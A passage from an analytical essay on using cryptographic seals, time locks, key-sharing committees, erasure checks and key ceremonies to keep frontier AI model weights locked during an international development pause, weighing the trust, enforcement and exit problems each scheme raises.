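Each entry on the list doubles the number of squarings, so B can check a trillion squarings with about 40 of these small proofs. Boneh and Naor had delays of hours or days in mind, but a three-year seal would need only about 56 proofs, even on a chip that does a squaring every 2 nanoseconds. Some later schemes are less suitable. Chvojka and Jager note in *Simple, Fast, Efficient, and Tightly-Secure Non-Malleable Non-Interactive Timed Commitments* that one from 2020 makes the committer solve the puzzle too, so A would need three years to make a three-year seal.

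B still doesn't know that the hidden value is A's data key. A could publish a hash of the data key, then prove in zero knowledge that the hidden value has this hash and decrypts the file to the declared weights. This proof would be slow because the file is large. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds for the main part of proving one 64-byte step of the hash function BLAKE3. At that rate, one GPU would need about a day to prove the hash of a two-terabyte file. If A built its cipher from the same hash function, proving the encryption should take roughly another day. Sable also doesn't yet have the zero-knowledge layer this proof would need.

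A cruder method needs no advanced proofs. A makes 100 puzzles, each containing a different random key, and publishes a hash of every key. B picks 99 of the puzzles, and A reveals their secret primes so that B can open them immediately. If all 99 are sound, A encrypts its weights with the key in the remaining puzzle. B would miss a single bad puzzle only if it were the one left unopened, a 1% chance. B then only has to check that A used that key, which inspectors can do during the encryption.

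With a committee, a dishonest A could hand out inconsistent shares. Verifiable secret sharing lets each keyholder check its own share, and Paul Feldman published a practical method for it in 1987. In the earlier example, A hid the key 11 in f(x) = 11 + 4x + x² mod 17, and keyholder 2 received the share 6. A also publishes the points 11G, 4G and G on an elliptic curve, where the multiples of G repeat every 17 steps. Keyholder 2 calculates 11G + 2 × 4G + 4 × G = 23G, which equals 6G, so the share is correct.

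Anyone with a large quantum computer could recover the key from the published points, a weakness that plain Shamir shares don't have. Torben Pedersen's version of the method removes this weakness by adding a second random polynomial.

### Why no message can prove erasure

Suppose A's computer deletes the weights and sends B a message meant to prove it. A could have copied the weights to a spare disk first and then had the computer do exactly the same thing. B would receive the same message either way, so no test of the message can reveal the copy. Random challenges, signatures and extra rounds of questions don't help, because the spare disk plays no part in the exchange.

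Researchers have designed proofs of secure erasure for small devices such as sensors. In a simple version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's whole memory and then asks for it back. If the device returns all of it, there was no room left for anything else. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out that such a protocol fails if the device can get another machine to do the work. Most designs therefore assume that the device is isolated. Their design assumes only that the device's connection to any such machine is relatively slow.

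Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) proves that if an accomplice can get arbitrarily close to the verifier, every protocol can end in a claim that the device erased its memory, even though the device never sent or received a message.

B could use the method on A's disks. Filling a 20-terabyte drive with random data at 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours, and reading the data back takes just as long. If the drive has no hidden spare capacity, this would show that it no longer holds the weights, but A could still have a copy on a drive in another building.

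### Deletion certificates from quantum physics

Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a cheat cannot first copy quantum data like that in Unruh's returnable time lock and then behave honestly. In *Proving Erasure* (2019), a user stores a message on somebody else's server, later orders its deletion, and receives a token that certifies the erasure.

In a typical scheme, the user writes each bit on a particle of light in one of two settings, without telling the server which. Reading a particle in the same setting gives the bit, but reading it in the other setting gives a random result and destroys the bit. The user masks the message with the bits written in setting 1 and uses the particles written in setting 2 as traps. To delete the message, the server reads every particle in setting 2 and reports the results. This gives the correct bit for every trap and destroys the bits that masked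 the message. If an earlier attempt to read the message had disturbed 100 traps, the server would have to guess 100 bits correctly, a chance of about 1 in 10^30.

Under the definition in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022), once the user accepts the deletion certificate, whatever the server has left must be almost identical regardless of which message it stored, so no later advance in mathematics or computing could recover the message.

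None of this applies to A's weights, because training produces them as ordinary numbers, which A can copy before anyone puts them into a quantum state.

### Inspection, logs and control of storage

B therefore has to rely on inspection, logs and control of storage. A would list every copy of the model, including training checkpoints, backups and the copies on machines that serve customers. Inspectors would compare the list with network logs and records of disk purchases, then watch A destroy each copy. The logs can reveal a copy that is missing from the list, but because A keeps them, they can't prove that no such copy exists. They are harder to falsify if A published a daily hash of them before the pause.

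Searching disks for a hidden copy is unlikely to work. If A changes one weight, the file's hash changes completely, and an encrypted copy looks like random data. A could also store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would lose some quality but shrink a two-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

Employees may be a better source of evidence about hidden copies, because somebody has to make the copy and others may have to help store or run it. A government could keep that group small, though. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and note their strong precedent.

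Storage controls work best if they begin before the model is finished. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside one data centre with strong security and close monitoring. They also propose limiting data flow in and out of a group of chips to prevent secret training, and the same limit would slow copying. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes would take 23 days to transfer out, although guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk. If A finished its model before such controls existed, B has only A's records for the earlier period.

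### A sealing ceremony

A and B could do most of these checks in a single event. The best precedent is the root key ceremony for DNSSEC, a system of signatures that lets computers detect forged entries in the internet's directory of names. IANA, which manages the top level of that directory, holds a ceremony every quarter and keeps the key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a key without revealing it.

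IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* requires about a dozen people to attend, including an administrator who follows a script, a witness who records every deviation from it, and an outside auditor. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven officers from outside organisations must use their smartcards to activate a module. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from safes, sealed bags and witnesses.

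A ceremony for A's model might go as follows:

1. An administrator from A runs a script that both sides have approved. Witnesses from B and a neutral country record any deviation. The keyholders and an auditor attend, and nobody is ever alone in the room.
2. Both sides inspect the machines, which have no network connection, and start them with software whose hash they have already published.
3. A loads the weights. The administrator reads out their hash, B's witnesses compare it with the one A published earlier, and they put their questions to the model.
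4. A and B each enter a secret random number into a security module, which combines the two with XOR to make the data key. Neither side can choose the key or see it.
5. The machines encrypt the weights, and the module locks the data key. With the same software, it also locks a dummy key for one hour, so that everyone can watch it open.
6. Enough keyholders enter their shares for a trial opening. The machines decrypt the file and confirm that its hash matches the original.
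7. Workers shred the module, the drives in the machines and every copy that A declared.
8. Both sides sign the script, the hashes, the serial numbers and the certificates of destruction.

Much of this follows IANA's practice. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also has the module generate the key and the administrator announce the key's fingerprint to the witnesses. IANA destroyed two old modules at its ceremony on 12 August 2026, and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the destruction certificate, the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. A would probably let only the auditor keep footage that showed A's trade secrets.

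The DNSSEC root key is created in the ceremony room, so witnesses can follow it from the start. They could follow A's data key in the same way, and B could be fairly confident that nobody had kept a copy of it, provided the module worked as claimed. But the weights would have been on A's machines for months before any witness arrived, so the witnesses could not rule out an earlier copy.

IANA can also be strict because it can replace a key by generating another. If it loses track of a device carrying a new key between its sites, its policy treats the key as compromised and forbids its use. A, however, can't undo any copying that took place during a gap in the records for one of its disks. The agreement should therefore specify how large a gap B will accept and what happens if the inspectors find a larger one.

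## Whether a seal enforces a pause or moves the trust

Suppose the ceremony goes well. A's encrypted model is in a guarded building, B's witnesses have signed the script, and the three-year pause begins. B now has to decide how much safer the seal makes it than A's promise alone not to run the model would.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcing limits on AI with collecting tax. An employer can withhold the tax from wages, or the tax office can discover an underpayment later and demand the money. A promise backed by sanctions works like the later demand. A seal should work like withholding, so that A never gets the chance to break the rule. That requires six things to be true:

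1. The encrypted file holds A's model.
2. No other copy of the weights exists.
3. Nobody can open the seal early.
4. The seal opens when the end terms occur.
5. The parties could write those terms in advance.
6. The sealed model is what the parties need to restrain.

### The file, the copies and the lock

Inspectors can confirm that the file holds the model A declared, but A may have a better one that it never mentioned. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* partly addresses this problem for models trained during the pause. It proposes that developers report any training run above 10^22 arithmetic operations before starting it, and hand over saved copies of the model on request. But the models that A and B want to seal already exist when the agreement begins, so for those B depends on its intelligence services. A would struggle to hide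 a frontier training run, which occupies thousands of chips for months, but it could more easily hide how good the resulting model was.

A single hidden copy of the weights defeats the seal, whatever lock it uses, and nobody can prove that there isn't one. The best reply is that weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and inspectors can monitor the chips under the agreement. But this seems to make the seal redundant, because inspectors who can catch A running a hidden copy can also catch it running a model that it never sealed.

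The seal still helps, because it makes a violation easier to recognise. A would keep running older, permitted models during the pause, and MIRI concedes in its draft treaty that checking how existing models are used is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. If A could lawfully keep the weights in plaintext, an inspector who found them on a server would have to show that A had used them for forbidden work. Under a seal, any plaintext copy is a breach, whatever A says it is for, and an employee who finds one knows it is worth reporting.

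B should weigh the risk of early opening against the risk of a hidden copy before adding more locks. If B puts the chance that A kept a copy at 30% and the chance that A can open the seal early at 5%, the chance that A has its model during the pause is 33.5%. A second, independent lock would cut the risk of early opening to 0.25%, but the total would still be 30.2%. Better inspections that halved the risk of a hidden copy would bring the total down to about 19% with only one lock. These percentages are made up, but B would need to be very confident in its inspectors before a second lock became more useful than better inspections.

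### Whether it opens, and on what terms

A seal that never opens harms only A, which won't join the pause if it expects to lose its model. A can protect itself by keeping the training code and data so that it could retrain the model. But then it could also get around the seal by retraining the model in the first year. B could demand that A seal the code and data too, but A's researchers would remember much of what they did.

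Writing the terms in advance may be harder than building the lock. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and none has criteria for ending the whole treaty once its goal is achieved. Mostly they specify how a member may leave. Finke therefore recommends that an AI agreement postpone setting such criteria. The pause would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

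A can't lock a key to conditions that haven't been written yet. A could lock it to the organisation's signature instead, but under Finke's plan the organisation doesn't exist on the first day, so it has no signing key. A committee would therefore have to hold part of the data key and lock that part to the conditions once they are written. This would work, but the committee could then open the model on any terms it liked.

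Finke also warns that companies with money at stake will work to satisfy a condition regardless of its purpose. Under an ordinary treaty, a government can object that a developer trained its model to pass the test. If A had encrypted its key to the test result, the objection would come after A had the key.

### Whether the sealed model is what matters

A seal takes one file away from A, but A can still make another. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued through a three-year seal, A could train an equal model with a 27th of the computation. A run that once needed 27,000 chips would need 1,000. According to the draft, data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are. Training a replacement would therefore become easier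 to hide as the pause went on, unless the agreement also slowed research, as the draft proposes.

A could prepare for this before the ceremony by saving millions of the model's answers and later using them to train a smaller imitation. Other countries may also catch up. According to the draft, a pause by the United States and China alone would last only until the next-closest developer reached their level, probably in a couple of years, so a three-year seal could still be in place after the pause it was meant to enforce had ended.

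These are good reasons not to rely on a seal alone, but a seal may still add something to limits on training. There is some evidence that denying developers their newest models would slow them down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a rule that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research. If the rule began in January 2027, the median estimate was that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the wait would apply to every new model and the postponement to a single run, but they suggest that developers' newest models now contribute a good deal to their research. How much a seal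 would slow A depends on how much better the sealed model is than the ones A may still use.

A could also leave the agreement. Finke would let a member withdraw after four months' notice, and MIRI's draft after twelve. If A had only promised not to use its model, it could keep the weights ready and start running them as soon as the notice expired. If a committee held part of the key, A would lose access to its model by leaving. This may be the biggest advantage of a seal over a promise, and it is also a reason for A to refuse to sign. A time lock alone would only make A wait for the date. MIRI's draft suggests that governments worried about withdrawals could go much further than cutting off access to one model, for instance by installing switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large chip clusters.

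### Who could cheat under each scheme

A sceptic can accept the mathematics and still argue that a seal only changes whom B has to trust. The table shows who has power over A's model under each scheme, assuming nobody has a hidden copy. The drand figures use the March 2025 count of 20 servers.

| Scheme | Who could open it early | Who could block its opening | Who judges whether the end terms have occurred |
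|---|---|---|---|
| A's promise | A | Nobody except A | A |
| Time-lock puzzle | The maker, if it kept the primes, or anyone with a much faster chip | Nobody, once A has a working puzzle | Nobody, since a number of steps stands in for the date |
| drand | 11 servers | 10 servers, or members who vote to retire the key | The servers, which can only tell the time |
| Committee, 5 of 7 | Five keyholders, including members of both blocs | Any three keyholders, so either bloc | The keyholders |
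| Witness encryption to a program | Anyone who finds a bug in the program or kept the secrets from its setup | Nobody, but a witness may never turn up | Whoever wrote the program |
| Signatures of 4 officials out of 7 | Any four officials | Any four officials | The officials |
| Chip-bound key | The manufacturer, its government, or anyone who can extract the chip's keys | The body that issues authorisations | The same body |
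| Date and committee together | Five keyholders and 11 servers | Any three keyholders, or 10 servers | The servers for the date, the keyholders for the rest |

The sceptic can go further and argue that the seal adds to the parties B must trust rather than moving B's trust from one party to another. B still has to trust A about hidden copies, and now it must also trust keyholders, server operators or chip manufacturers.

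The number of trusted parties matters less than how many of them would have to cheat together. A can break a promise alone, but to open a 5-of-7 key early it needs its own three keyholders, the neutral one and at least one of B's. B chose its keyholders and can watch and prosecute them, so it is relying mainly on its own people. A is in the same position if B tries to open B's model early. Two rivals that don't accept each other's word could therefore both accept this arrangement.

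Keyholders can meet in secret, so collusion could go unseen. The agreement can require them to use their shares only in front of witnesses, which would make a secret meeting itself a breach. The conspirators would still need somebody from B's side, and that person might report them.

This defence applies only after the sealing. If A copied the weights beforehand, it can use that copy without any keyholder's help, so B still has to trust A not to have made one.

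### Clipper and Ukraine

In 1993 the US government announced a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in if they had legal authority. For each chip, two agencies would each keep a string, and combining the two with XOR would give that chip's key. Leaving keys with a third party is called key escrow.

The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the escrow. Each call carried a block of data that the police needed to find the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected that block. After about 65,000 tries, a caller could expect to find a false block that the other chip accepted. The call stayed encrypted, but the police could not use the escrowed key to open it. Callers could also avoid the chip and use other encryption. Similarly, A can seal a useless file or keep a copy elsewhere. The government gave up on Clipper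 within a few years.

When officials again asked for access to encrypted messages, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and twelve colleagues, including Blaze and Rivest, opposed it in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They argued that such access would make systems more complex, force companies to keep keys that they should delete after use, and create stores of keys that would attract attackers. They also asked which governments would get access to a product sold worldwide.

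The first two objections are weaker against sealed models. The police wanted quick, secret access to millions of people's messages, whereas a seal has a few keys that keyholders can store offline and that nobody should use for years. Attackers would have at least as much reason to target the keys, because a handful of shares would protect some of the most valuable files in the world. The question about governments also remains, because a keyholder who lives in A's country may have to obey A's courts.

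Ukraine is a more hopeful precedent, at least in part. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. An agreement signed that month gave Ukraine's leader, among others, a veto on paper over any decision by Russia's president to use them, but Moscow controlled the launch codes.

Some experts thought Ukraine could take full control of the weapons within 12 to 18 months. It had the warheads, and its factories had built some of the missiles. In 1994 it agreed to give them up in return for compensation and for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia broke its assurances in 2014 by seizing Crimea.

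For more than four years, one country had the weapons and another had the codes. They distrusted each other, but this arrangement gave them time to negotiate. Encryption should hold up better than launch codes did, because an engineer with a warhead can try to replace its lock, while owning a disk does not help anyone find a 256-bit key. A 5-of-7 key would also give both sides a veto that works in practice, not just formally.

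Ukraine could not get its weapons back when Russia later broke its word. If A can open its model only with B's consent, A has to consider what it would do if B also broke its word.

### Four situations

**The date arrives and the danger is unresolved.** If A locked its key only to a drand round, the model opens on time, as the parties agreed. A then has the weights, and B is back to relying on a promise. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the governing council, at first just the United States and China, makes changes only by consensus, so existing limits stay in place when the two disagree. A committee in which each bloc has a veto would likewise keep the restraint on the model during a disagreement, while a time lock would end it on the set date.

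Any lock therefore favours either A or B in a deadlock, and they have to negotiate over which. Finke adds that developers who expect a pause to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare. By the last month, A could have its staff and data centres ready to use the model on the day it opens, which would make a late extension harder to agree on.

**A thief copies the file.** The seal works well here, because the thief could have run plain weights that same day. With a committee, the thief can't read the file without the key. With drand, A needs the extra layer of encryption under its own key. The sceptic is right that A must then trust whoever guards that key, but a key is easier to guard than the whole model.

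The stolen copy is still a risk after the seal opens, because the thief can decrypt it if the data key leaks, even a year later. A should therefore decrypt the model once, encrypt it again under a new key and destroy the old one.

**One bloc refuses to sign after the terms have been met.** Suppose the evaluators make the agreed safety finding, but B's three keyholders won't release their shares unless A makes a trade concession. The sceptic's case is strongest here, because the lock has given B leverage over A. A could complain under a procedure like the one in MIRI's draft, which gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. But the draft's council then decides by consensus, and B would have a seat on it.

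A partial remedy is to limit how long a refusal can last. A could add a second rule under which the whole key opens after five years without the committee's involvement. B's refusal at the end of year three would then delay A's access to the model by two years instead of blocking it permanently. However, the parties could no longer extend the seal beyond year five, even if both wanted to.

**A defensive emergency calls for the model.** In some emergencies, the keyholders would have time to meet. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to match the leading signatories and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months. A large cyberattack might leave the keyholders a few hours, and if B or one of its allies were behind it, B's keyholders would presumably refuse to help.

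A chip-bound key is the best fit because its licence can expire. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can tighten certain limits immediately in an urgent case, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A and B could follow this model and let a similar official authorise 30 days of defensive work on monitored chips. They could not do the same with a released data key, because nobody can make A forget it. Scher and Thiergart doubt the security of existing AI chips, so for now A would have to defend itself with whatever models the pause still allowed.

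### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to MIRI's draft treaty, they wanted it to last until most scientists agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The statement is about developing new systems, not storing old ones, but A and B could adopt the same two conditions for opening their models.

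No lock can detect a scientific consensus. A could name 100 scientists and split its key so that any 80 of them can release the key by signing an agreed sentence. The cryptography would be straightforward, but the result would depend on who chose the 100. Any 21 could block the release, and over several years some would change their minds, retire or die. The sentence would also be a prediction about a technology nobody had built yet, so a signature could show only what a scientist believed.

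A condition based on public support can be met by chance, though support seems easier to measure. Suppose A's key is released when a polling institute signs a result of at least 60% in favour, and the institute polls 1,000 people every month. If true support is steady at 57%, each poll has about a 3% chance of reaching 60% through sampling error alone. Over 36 months, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. One such poll is enough, because the key cannot be taken back once released. Requiring three such results in a row would make an accidental release very unlikely. A referendum would avoid sampling error, but the parties would have to agree on whose public should vote, and not every government in the pause would hold a free one.

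### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but calls for a slower pace. Lifland quotes the proposal as requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

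The timing would be easy to build into a seal. Ninety days is about 2.6 million drand rounds, and the agency could hold a second part of the key, which would let it extend the wait. A lock of a few months is also much less exposed to new attacks, or to the closure of a network, than one that must last three years.

But a seal would prevent far too much. Amodei's rule covers one use of the model and leaves the developer free to test it, sell it or apply it to medicine. Nobody can do any of that while the weights are encrypted. A seal would also prevent the outside testing of frontier models that the same essay proposes.

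A chip that runs only approved programs comes closer to the rule, although someone would have to decide which coding tasks count as AI research. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for future ones. A developer could also train the refusal out of its model, so the chips would have to accept only weights with an approved hash.

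Anthropic has unilaterally promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and supposes, optimistically, that dangerous AI is six model generations away, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Lifland is less dismissive and estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

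### Stored weights and the right to leave

MIRI's draft would let owners keep running models that predate the agreement on monitored chips, without sealing or deleting them. Other countries would not gain access to these models. The draft counts any further training on them as "post-training" and caps it at 10^23 operations. By its count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded its main training limit by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, and a seal could cover only unreleased weights. It would be most useful for a model that is too dangerous to run even under monitoring, a case that the draft leaves to more invasive controls.

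The draft's possible conditions for lifting the limits include years of success in solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. A lock could check only that somebody had signed a statement that these conditions were met. The draft's decision process would be much easier to build into a lock. A key that needs both the United States and China would match the council's consensus rule exactly, and each country could divide its half among several people so that losing one share didn't make the model unrecoverable. The council would also hold a review conference every three years, a natural time to release or renew a three-year seal.

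Finke's five-year term and two-year extension would be almost as simple, with one lock for the date and a committee for the extension. Withdrawal after four months' notice is harder, because A can't choose a drand round without knowing when it might give notice. In principle, A could use witness encryption to lock its key to the statement "a Bitcoin block contains A's signed notice of withdrawal, and about 17,500 valid blocks follow it". To get its model back, A would have to publish the notice and wait roughly four months while miners added the blocks.

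A could use this route at any time, so the seal would guarantee B a pause of only four months, whatever length the treaty announced. But B would see the notice as soon as A published it. To recover the model this way without warning B, A would have to mine four months of blocks in secret, competing with all the world's Bitcoin miners. A government that would never sign away its right to leave might accept this kind of seal, and its rival would get a warning that it might never get if the government simply broke a promise.
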